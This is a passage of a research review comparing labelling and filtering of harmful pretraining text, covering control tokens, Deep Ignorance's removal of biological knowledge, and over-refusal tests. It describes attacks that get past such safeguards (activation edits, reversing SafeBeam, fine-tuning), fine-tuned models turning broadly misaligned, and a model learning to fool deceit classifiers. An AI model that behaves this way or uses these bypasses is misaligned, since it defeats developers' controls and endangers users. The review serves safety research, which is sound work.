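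The instruction-trained Pythia lost its advantage against stronger attackers. Castillo and colleagues also trained a separate language model for each concept to write endings that suppress it. These models suppressed 21 of the 47 concepts that Pythia had expressed clearly, but only 2 of 37 for Mancelle-3B. Under the soft-prompt attack, Pythia's score fell by two-thirds.

An attacker who can edit the model's internal activity does much better against Mancelle-3B. Subtracting the direction that represents the concept removed up to 39% of the concept score while preserving at least 80% of the text's fluency. This result is about average for the methods tested. In another attack, the artificial tokens could also write arbitrary values into 14 of the model's layers, which lowered the concept score from 1.33 to 0.38. The separate input therefore protects the model when users can only type, but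 offers little protection when they can download and alter the weights.

A language model judge assigned these scores, so small differences mean little. Three people who rated 150 replies gave exactly the same concept score as the judge 60% of the time, and the same score as each other 54% of the time.

### The smaller model and its controls

Pythia and Mancelle-3B differ in training data as well as in method. For a closer comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-400M (412 million parameters, 2,074 labels) and an ordinary model (399 million parameters) on the same documents. Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for the concept. The ordinary model scored 0.76 with an instruction in the prompt and 0.93 with a small add-on trained separately for each concept. Adding a vector to its internal activity raised its score to 1.43 but made the text almost unreadable. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M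 still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83.

The recipe suits Mancelle-400M better than it suits ordinary models. Cutting and rejoining documents raised Mancelle-400M's concept score by 12.2% at full strength, but seems to have made ordinary models slightly harder to steer. The comparison also changes two things at once, because Mancelle-400M has both labels from the start and a separate input for them. The study doesn't include a model that saw the same labels as ordinary tokens in its pretraining text, so it can't show how much the separate input adds.

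The paper also does not test for harmful output. Its concepts are topics such as rental services or mortgages, and it does not measure toxicity or attack success. The nearest thing to a safety test is a set of experiments on steering away from a concept. This worked best when the software reversed the labels for that concept, which suppressed it with less loss of fluency than the other methods. Describing in words what to avoid made the concept more common, apparently because the program that turns descriptions into labels detected the topic but not the negation.

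Castillo and colleagues did not test any fine-tuning after their own instruction tuning. The control survived that stage, but every conversation in it was labelled, and 361,000 of the conversations trained the model to follow unusual labels. The result therefore does not show whether the control would survive later fine-tuning on unlabelled text.

### What the control cost

The next table gives the main capability results. ChatCORE is an average over several tests, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. MMLU tests general knowledge using multiple-choice questions with four options, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems.

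| Model | ChatCORE | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | 0.317 | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.338 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| Mancelle-400M | 0.154 | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary model, 399 million parameters | 0.221 | 30.0% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary model, 286 million parameters | 0.213 | 29.0% | 11.0% |

Castillo and colleagues describe the gap between Mancelle-3B and Pythia as minor and attribute it to the repeated training data. The results for the smaller models are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Mancelle-400M solved only 2 programming problems, while the two ordinary models trained on the same documents solved 17 and 18. The parameters used for the encoder can't explain this difference either, since the 286-million-parameter model has the same text network as Mancelle-400M but no encoder.

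One possible cause is that the model writes from labels it predicted itself, which are less accurate than the labels it saw in training. When Mancelle-3B received labels computed from the correct text, its ChatCORE score rose to 0.349, although such labels also reveal something about the answer. Training settings may also matter, because Mancelle-400M was trained without weight decay, a common guard against overfitting, while the ordinary models were trained with it.

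Labelling also takes a lot of compute. It used 5–10% of the compute budget for Mancelle-3B, and the share was that low only because the researchers labelled 54 billion tokens and reused them. For a dataset of the same total size without repetition, they estimate labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

### Labels for deceit and other abstract traits

Dearnaley proposes labeling traits that matter more than rudeness to the control of advanced AI. A classifier would put opening and closing tags around every passage in the pretraining data in which the writer deceives someone, seeks power or plans a crime. At inference, the software would ban the opening tag for deceit, as it bans the "bad" token.

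He also suggests tags for emotions and for context. A customer service system could ban the tag for anger, while a program for writing novels could allow it. Instead of banning a tag, the software could make it less likely by adding a negative number b to its score before the scores become probabilities, which multiplies the tag's odds by e<sup>b</sup>. With b = −3, a tag with a probability of 20% drops to about 1.2%. A character in a story could still lose her temper, but only where the plot made anger very likely.

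Before the software sets a banned tag's probability to zero, it can use that probability as a warning, much as SafeBeam reads the probability of the harmfulness tag. If the probability of the deceit tag jumps from 0.1% to 30% after a user's message, the user may be trying to manipulate the model, and the operator can step in.

Dearnaley argues that such a ban would be more reliable than an instruction to be honest. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and the context determines which kind it imitates. A character introduced as honest may turn out to be a liar, because that is a common plot twist and liars claim to be honest. Later text can also weaken the effect of an instruction, while a ban applies at every token.

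He expects the classifier to be easier to build than a detector for lies told by an advanced AI, because it only has to recognise deceit in past writing by people who were not trying to fool it. The classifier must still distinguish deceiving from describing deceit, or the model could no longer warn a user about a scam.

The proposal depends most on the accuracy of this classifier, and deceit is much harder to recognise than an insult. The sentence "This car has never been in an accident" reads the same in an honest advertisement and a dishonest one. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two, and often people can't either.

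Mistakes of this kind limit what the ban can achieve. Suppose 2% of the statements in some context are deceptive, and the classifier finds half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. By the earlier odds formula, a model that has learned the labels perfectly and can't use the deceit tag will still deceive about 1% of the time. The remaining deceit will all be of the kind the classifier missed, so it may also be the hardest for people to notice. The warning would fail in the same cases, because the model learned to give the deceit tag a low probability for such passages.

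Even with an accurate classifier, the model would have to identify its own deceit as the same kind of behavior it saw in human writing. Dearnaley therefore thinks the method could work up to roughly human-level AI, but probably not for a far more capable system that invents new forms of bad behavior. He also expects skilled attackers to find inputs that get past what the model has learned about the tags, as they do with other classifiers.

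The argument also assumes a model that mainly predicts text and has no aims of its own. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can break this assumption. If deceptive answers earn high rewards, training can make them more common while the tag's probability stays low. Dearnaley warns against the related practice of rewarding a model directly for passing the classifiers, because it could learn to fool them.

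Dearnaley reports no experiment of his own. Castillo and colleagues show that a model can learn hundreds of labels at once and follow them under pressure, which supports one part of his idea. But those labels mostly describe subject matter, which is visible in the text. Testing a label for deceit would require a large collection of statements for which researchers know both the truth and what the writer believed. Because every change to the labels requires another round of pretraining, Dearnaley suggests trying them out through fine-tuning first.

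## Keeping harmful text under a label or removing it

Filtering and labelling target the same distribution of text if both are applied to the same unit, so the choice between them depends on how else the harmful text affects a model. Supporters of keeping the text argue that a model can't recognize or refuse something absent from its training data. Opponents reply that a model trained with labels still retains what it learned from the harmful text, and that anyone who controls the label can use it to request more. Each side has supporting experiments, but mostly on different kinds of harm.

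### Training on only the safest text

Maini and colleagues tested a drastic form of removal by pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on text with a safety score of 0, the safest on their scale. This model and the others in the comparison then went through safety instruction tuning, followed by benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. The comparison uses the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning because, right after the safety tuning, even a model with standard pretraining complied with almost no harmful requests.

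| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The model pretrained on only the safest text complied with harmful requests more often than the one pretrained on all the text. Maini and colleagues explain that a model without any experience of unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the test allows other explanations. Safety tuning exposed all the models to harmful requests, so this one had seen some, but only late in training. A filter that keeps only text scored 0 also removes mild profanity, casual medical advice and much ordinary adult conversation, and that loss could have affected the result. The stepwise test didn't include a model whose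 pretraining data excluded only the worst text, scored 4 or 5, which is the filter most developers would consider.

The later steps made a larger difference. Adding the rewritten text brought the rate 10.2 points below that of the safest text alone, and adding the refusals lowered it by another 8.5. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the greatest improvement, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than either of the others. Each step builds on the one before, so the measured effect of each might have been different in another order.

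These gains came from new text about harmful subjects, not from the harmful text itself. In one example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. The results therefore support exposing the model to the subject, but the original wording may be unnecessary. The comparison includes labelled harmful text only when the harmfulness tag is added. The further fall to about 8% is this study's best evidence for keeping such text under a label, although fine-tuning and decoding may have contributed.

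### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the cleaned web corpus C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

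Their reasoning concerns the geometry of a model's internal activity. A model tends to represent a concept as a direction in that activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\ne i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a concept's direction, with length 1. Entanglement measures how much pushing the model along one direction also moves other concepts, from 0 (none of them move) to 1 (some other concept moves just as far). In a toy model with 4 dimensions to represent 12 sequences, the sequences that were rare in training were the most entangled, and adding more examples of them lowered their entanglement to about the level of the rest. If toxicity is similarly rare in a clean corpus, steering a model away from it will disturb unrelated abilities.

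The billion-parameter models behaved roughly as this predicts. Simple classifiers that each read the activity of a single attention head (one of the model's many small processing units) distinguished toxic from harmless text about one percentage point better, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained without any. The average difference was small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering relies on those heads. The models also became steadily better at answering whether a text was toxic with more 4chan data. This bears directly on the claim that a model needs exposure to harmful text to recognize it. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text weakens a model's ability to identify it.

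They then corrected the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activity of 30 chosen attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The last column of the table gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text, a measure of how much the correction damaged the model. Lower values are better throughout the table.

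| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean text, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Numeric labels | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Sentence labels | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
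| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was the most toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering. Comparing the two at equal steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering damaged it much more. At a similar loss (2.85 and 2.88), the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen but no less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again.

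The benefit of the toxic text also depended on the method of correction. After preference tuning, the score on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model, 19.9 with 5% 4chan and 13.0 with 10%. After supervised fine-tuning, it fell only from 28.0 with no 4chan to 25.8 with 10%. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers, which succeeded in 46% of cases against the clean model with strong steering and in 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference is 15 out of 200 prompts, which could easily be chance.

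The two labelled rows use the label formats of Prabhumoye and colleagues, and their results are puzzling. The labels halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely changed it on RealToxicityPrompts, where the NVIDIA study had found large reductions. One possible reason is that the labelled models may have trained on C4 alone, which has hardly any toxic text to label. Li and colleagues don't say whether these models saw any 4chan posts. The study supports keeping toxic text when some correction follows. But it lacks a model trained on the 4chan mixture with labels, so it doesn't show whether labelling toxic text works better or worse than leaving it unlabelled and steering afterwards.

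### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for removing harmful text is strongest when the harm comes from what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* studies models whose weights anyone can download and retrain, so safeguards in the surrounding software can't be relied on. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning a set of biological facts, chosen as a proxy for knowledge useful in planning a biological attack. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents.

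To measure what the filtered models did not know, the researchers started from a public test with four options per question. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the answers right, compared with 25% from guessing, so they made two new versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second removed the list of options and compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

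They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the forbidden subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model internally processes chosen subjects.

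A label would offer little protection against an attacker who has the weights, because the model has still learned the harmful facts and the attacker can prompt it with the "bad" label to get them. If the harmful text was filtered out instead, the attacker has to train the model on documents that contain the facts, and good documents are expensive. *Deep Ignorance* puts the cost of the datasets and tests it used at over $200,000, and those cover only fairly harmless substitutes for the dangerous material. The researchers concede that 10,000 training steps take little computation, so the protection depends largely on how hard such documents are to obtain.

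Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract before the question. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Someone who can find the text might not need the model's help. A company that hosts its own model could also make use of this weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of the removed material for trusted users only. This would give the selective access that a label is meant to give, while storing the dangerous facts outside the weights.

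The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology in place of the true facts. Mixing documents with false biology into midtraining gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that these documents familiarized the models with biological language, which helped them guess.

### Why facts and manners may need different treatment

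These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who found that reducing the amount of harmful text in the training data could make a model less safe. *Deep Ignorance* investigated the conflict by attacking Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of harmful answers also got past their safeguards.

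*Deep Ignorance* proposes distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model that has read no insults still knows the words for stupidity and the tone of an angry letter, so it can learn to write insults from a few examples. But a detailed laboratory procedure depends on particular facts that general fluency can't supply. Those facts appear in a small number of documents, so removing the documents also removes the model's ability to give the procedure.

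The knowledge a model needs to behave well differs in the same way. It can hardly avoid veiled insults without some idea of what insults look like, but it can decline a request for help with a dangerous pathogen just by recognizing the subject, without knowing the procedure.

This is a hypothesis, as the researchers say, and the studies behind it differ in much more than the type of harm. *Deep Ignorance* tested base models with quiz questions, while Maini and colleagues tested smaller, instruction-tuned models for compliance. Many harms also fall between the two types. Writing a phishing email takes a willingness to deceive and some general skill, but few rare facts. A compliance test may count an eager but useless answer as a success, and a knowledge test doesn't measure willingness.

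If the distinction holds, a developer should remove documents with dangerous technical detail and keep abusive text under a label. A single scale from 0 to 5 can't support that policy, because violent threats and instructions for illegal acts get the same score. The scorer would have to identify the type of harm as well as its severity. None of these studies tested removal and labeling together.

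### What a current developer removes

Developers who say they filter harmful content don't necessarily filter dangerous knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active per token. The company filtered the model's 23.8 trillion training tokens to remove sensitive personal data and sexual or other content unsuitable for the workplace. It also removed duplicates, partly to reduce memorization, but left filters for specific harms to future models.

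Beam's test results fit that description. The model correctly answered 52% of 107 text-only questions from a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third place among 13 open models. Removing sexual content and phone numbers would not be expected to affect its knowledge of virology, and evidently no other step in the pipeline removed that knowledge.

Reflection AI relies on later training for most of Beam's safe behavior. It fine-tuned Beam on examples of reasoning about safety principles, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. In the company's own conversational tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The company credits these results to the whole process, so they don't measure the filter's contribution.

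The company rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", which in its framework means no material increase in danger over comparable open models. This reasoning weakens the case for any single developer to remove dangerous facts, since an attacker can get the same facts from another model. But it would also justify every developer in leaving the facts in as long as the others do.

Beam also shows how little raw web text reaches a modern model. After removing duplicates, Reflection AI had 52.7 trillion tokens of mostly English web text, and quality filters cut that to 9.7 trillion. A developer who wanted to label harmful text would be working only with what passed such filters. Results from the 2023 studies and from Maini and colleagues' raw-data model may therefore apply less well to current corpora.

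### Asking for the "bad" kind

When Korbak and colleagues posted their 2023 results online, several readers asked what the model did when given the "bad" token. The researchers replied that it tended to write toxic text, but that they had not systematically studied how its output differed between the "bad" and "good" tokens. They added that only about the safest 5% of sentences had the "good" token and the other 95% had the "bad" one, so text generated with the "bad" token is often harmless.

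A short calculation shows how much. For a model that has learned the labels perfectly,

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{bad})=\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{bad})}\le\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{0.95}$$

In "bad" mode, such a model is at most about 5% more likely to write something toxic than a model with standard pretraining (at most 4.2% if the standard rate is 4%). A looser threshold makes the "bad" token much more dangerous. In the earlier example, where only 8% of text was labelled bad, 40% of the output after that token was toxic. A strict threshold therefore makes the "bad" label too vague to help an attacker much. The harmfulness tag, however, is useful to an attacker, because someone with the weights could run SafeBeam in reverse, keeping the continuations with the highest tag probability.

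According to the same exchange, the filter in the 2023 comparison kept the best 25% of documents, and the filtered model trained on them about four times. The label was therefore stricter than the filter as well as finer-grained, which is another reason not to draw general conclusions about removal from that comparison.

One reader suggested deleting the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the weights before release. The researchers answered that one could also block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. A simpler safeguard for a hosted model is to strip the token from user input. Labels written as sentences, such as "This is a toxic post", are harder to filter because users can paraphrase them.

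Deleting the token removes the most convenient way to request bad text, but what the model learned from the text after that token stays in its other parameters. An attacker with the weights could search for a new vector with the same effect, or fine-tune the model on a few toxic examples. This is a serious objection to labeling dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, though it may not matter much for abusive language, because ordinary models can write insults too.

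### When the context works like a label

A model might also enter its "bad" mode without anyone requesting it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can start to behave badly in general, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Several remedies seemed to stop it, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether they had.

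In one experiment, they wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes and then asked it ordinary questions. None of its answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. The rate for a question about making quick money rose from 0% to 4.3% when it mentioned the maritime industry.

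Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations gave a stronger effect. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. An instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, raised the rate to 22.3% with 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5%. Further fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of good behavior didn't remove the effect either.

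The remedy closest to conditional training is inoculation prompting. Developers add a sentence to the bad training examples that permits the behavior, such as a statement that cheating is allowed on this task, and leave it out when they use the model. The sentence serves as a label for bad behavior, and it kept the misbehavior out of standard tests. But the sentence predictably triggered the misbehavior when it was present, and so did harmless sentences of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. This problem shrank but persisted when the model learned from its own earlier answers or from examples that included reasoning.

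If this carried over to pretraining, sentence labels would be at more risk than control tokens. "This is a non-toxic post" differs from the label for toxic text by a single prefix, whereas an invented token resembles nothing in ordinary writing. But conditional training has an advantage over inoculation prompting. The model trains on huge numbers of examples with each label, which should help it learn the difference between them. In an inoculated dataset, the opposite instruction may never appear.

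In all their experiments, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned finished assistants on narrow datasets, with at most 6,000 examples in the recipe experiment. They suggest that the results are relevant to pretraining, where bad examples are also diluted with good ones, but they didn't pretrain a model to test this. The most striking part of the finding is the least certain to carry over, because a model at the start of pretraining doesn't have the settled character that a few thousand bad examples can distort in a finished assistant. Harmful web text also comes from many sources, so it has no single cue like fish or Python strings.

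The dependence on context itself almost certainly carries over, because a model trained on next-token prediction learns which text follows which context. In a labelled model's training data, abuse follows the "bad" token, but it also appears on certain forums, in certain layouts and after certain turns of phrase. A user can still supply any of these cues without the token. Tests with neutral prompts will miss this, so a developer should also test the model, with the "good" label, in the settings where its training data was worst.

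Removal reduces this risk only as far as the scorer is accurate. The harmful documents that a filter misses stay in the data, unlabeled and thinly spread among good ones. They probably share whatever feature caused the scoring errors, and that feature could then serve as the cue for harmful text.

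## Effects on capability and helpfulness

Supporters of labelling expect it to reduce a model's capability less than filtering does, because the model still learns from all the text. Labelled models have done about as well as ordinary ones in most tests. But filtered models often did too, the models were small, and several of the tests left out the label that makes the output safe.

### Closeness to a stronger model

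Korbak and colleagues measured general capability mainly by how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They drew 4,096 passages of at most 64 tokens from GPT-3 (for the code task, from OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex) and estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi(x_n\mid\text{good})}$$

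Lower divergence from a much stronger model's predictions is better, assuming that models with similar predictions to that model are more capable. On the toxicity task, conditional training had the lowest divergence of the five objectives that used scores. Filtering had the highest on both the personal data and code style tasks.

Measuring divergence from GPT-3 penalises a model for obeying its label. GPT-3 writes some text that the scorer would reject, and a model that followed the "good" token perfectly would give that text a probability of zero, which would make the divergence infinite. Some of the apparent loss is therefore the intended effect of the method. Korbak and colleagues similarly point out that the measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was.

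On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, conditional training was slightly more accurate than standard pretraining for both the toxicity and the personal-data models. The researchers also fine-tuned these models on eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, to test how useful their internal representations are, regardless of what text they tend to generate. The GLUE scores are averages over the eight tasks and three runs.

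| Pretraining objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training scored within a point of standard pretraining. Filtering out personal data did too, and filtering out toxicity fell only 1.1 points behind, which is a good result given that the toxicity filter discarded three-quarters of the documents.

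On toxicity, reward weighting barely beat a network with no pretraining, which scored 53.4. The cause may be batch size. For toxicity, both regression methods used batches 16 times as large as the other objectives did, so their models got one-sixteenth as many updates from the same data. On personal data, where every objective used the same batch size, the gap with the other objectives nearly disappeared.

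### Code generation

The clearest loss from conditional training was on HumanEval, which uses automatic tests to check short Python programs written by a model. Korbak and colleagues measured whether models solved each problem within 10 attempts and within 100. Models trained with preference scores fell further behind standard pretraining on HumanEval than on the language tests. Filtering was the only method that closed the gap, and it did so only with 100 attempts. Conditional training did no better than filtering or the two regression methods.

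How the software handled labels may explain part of this. In training, about 99% of code lines had a control token. In the HumanEval test, the software put one "good" token at the start and then blocked the model from generating either control token, so the model wrote every later line without a label. When the researchers measured divergence from Codex, they inserted "good" between all the lines. They report no HumanEval result with a label on every line, so the HumanEval result could reflect a loss of programming ability, unfamiliarity with unlabelled code, or both.

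Reduced variety could also hurt, because repeating a failed attempt doesn't help. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 39% chance of solving the problem (1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>). If the model writes only ten different programs and repeats each ten times, the chance is about 5%.

### Diversity

Korbak and colleagues measured how varied the text from the toxicity and personal-data models was. They calculated the entropy of the words in 2,048 samples, which is high when a model uses many words about equally often. They also calculated the share of distinct words within each sample, which is low when a model repeats itself. Conditional training lowered the entropy but hardly increased repetition. Unlikelihood training and the two regression methods had the opposite effect, and none of the changes was severe.

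Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since only a subset of the text is labelled "good". The loss can be roughly estimated. If all sentences are equally likely and 5% are labelled "good", about the share in the toxicity experiment, restricting the model to those sentences removes log<sub>2</sub> 20, or 4.3 bits, of uncertainty per sentence. That is about 0.2 bits per token in a 20-token sentence. A model with a perplexity of 13 (on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens) has 3.7 bits of uncertainty per token, so the text should still vary a great deal. The loss matters more if the scorer gives low scores to a whole dialect or subject.

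### Language tasks and bias detection

Prabhumoye and colleagues tested larger models on five language tasks, covering word prediction, logical inference and common sense. They also tested whether the models could recognise social bias, such as whether a post was offensive or an insult was intentional. Each prompt included solved examples of the task. The table shows average accuracy on the language tasks and average AUC on four bias tasks. AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50 is equivalent to guessing.

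| Model and training samples | Accuracy: standard | Filtering | Sentence label | AUC: standard | Filtering | Sentence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million, 96 million | 47.5 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| 357 million, 150 million | 48.2 | 48.5 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| 1.3 billion, 96 million | 52.6 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 55.9 | 53.9 |
| 1.3 billion, 150 million | 54.4 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
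| 8.3 billion, 150 million | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

Accuracy hardly changed. Across the four smaller combinations, sentence labels improved bias detection by 1.3%, or about 0.7 points, and filtering improved it by 2.5%. Neither gain means much because these models scored so close to chance. One variant with numeric labels scored 47.6, which is worse than chance.

In the 8.3-billion-parameter models, labels raised the AUC for bias detection by 7 points and filtering raised it by 6.3, so improving bias detection didn't require labelled toxic text. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that filtering did well because clean text replaced the toxic documents. When they removed toxic documents from a smaller model's data without replacing them, bias detection fell by 8% and accuracy by 1%.

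The models took all these tests without a label in the prompt, whereas the 61% drop in toxicity probability required one, so the two results come from different uses of the same models. This also weakens the comparison with DExperts, which steers a model during generation using two others, one trained on toxic text and one on clean text. DExperts reduced toxicity probability by 69.5% and accuracy by 15%, while the labels reduced them by 63.5% and 1.3%. The accuracy loss for DExperts presumably includes the effect of steering, but the loss for the labelled model excludes the effect of the label.

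Only one capability test used the nontoxic label. The models turned structured data into sentences, which a program scored by their overlap with reference answers. With the sentence label, the score was higher than with standard pretraining in three of the four smaller combinations and 3.5% lower in the fourth. This is reassuring for short factual writing but provides little evidence about harder tasks.

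### Benchmarks after safety pretraining

Maini and colleagues tested their 1.7-billion-parameter models on nine benchmarks. The table shows the average across all nine and the individual results for GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (factual questions) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Pretraining data | Average | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
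| Only text with a score of 0 | 42.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| With rewritten text | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| With refusals and moral education as well | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

The averages differ by less than a point. The mathematics score was already low and fell by a third between the first row and the last, and factual recall dropped by about two points. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on the safest text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but the model trained that way had practically the same average as the one trained on raw text.

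These results are only indirect evidence about conditional training, because Maini and colleagues report benchmark scores for the changes to the data but not for the model with harmfulness tags or for SafeBeam. SafeBeam often discards the most likely continuation even in harmless text, so its effect on mathematics or factual answers is worth measuring.

### Refusing harmless requests

A safer model can become less helpful by refusing requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. To measure this over-refusal, Maini and colleagues tested models on 300 harmless requests from PHTest, a collection of such prompts. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and both kinds of refusal counted as over-refusal.

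The paper is inconsistent about the outcome. Its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", while the results section reports no apparent loss of helpfulness and even describes the safety-pretrained model as more helpful on these requests. A modest loss would be easy to miss in a test of this size. If a model refuses 20% of 300 requests, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so the results rule out a large increase in refusals but not a small one.

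### Tokens spent on labels and unfamiliar text

Control tokens on every sentence can take up nearly 5% of the training tokens, leaving less room for ordinary text. Gao and colleagues, who put web addresses in front of documents, found that training their standard 1.6-billion-parameter model on 50% more tokens raised its average score on ten tasks from 55.7 to 56.7. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, 5% fewer tokens would lower the average score by roughly 0.1 points. The NVIDIA comparison does not measure this loss, because the standard models had padding in the same 48 positions per sample.

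Performance drops much more when a model trained only on labelled text is used without labels. When Gao and colleagues put an address in front of every training document and tested the model with no address, its average score fell from 55.7 to 50.3. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell from 42.7 to 28.8, not far above guessing. Such a model relies on the label to identify the kind of text, and every document it was trained on started with one.

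Leaving a small share of the text unlabelled solves the problem. The average score was 56.4 when 10% of the documents were unlabelled throughout training and 56.7 when the same share of unlabelled text was saved for the end. Both scores were higher than with standard pretraining.

If the labels mark safety, leaving some ordinary web text unlabelled would also teach the model to write insults when the label is missing. A developer could instead leave only approved text unlabelled, which would combine labelling with some filtering.

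### Labels that speed up learning

Conditioning on web addresses improved capability. The model trained this way by Gao and colleagues scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens, matching standard pretraining on 240 billion tokens with 33% less data. The method also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it worked on three different web corpora. Each result comes from a single run, however, and the effect varied by task. The score on one science test rose by 5.2 points, while scores on three of the ten tasks fell slightly.

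The meaning of the address was unimportant. Replacing each site's address with its own random string gave the same average of 56.7, while reducing the address to its ending, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2. Learning which documents belong together seems to help. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may simply better organise what it learns.

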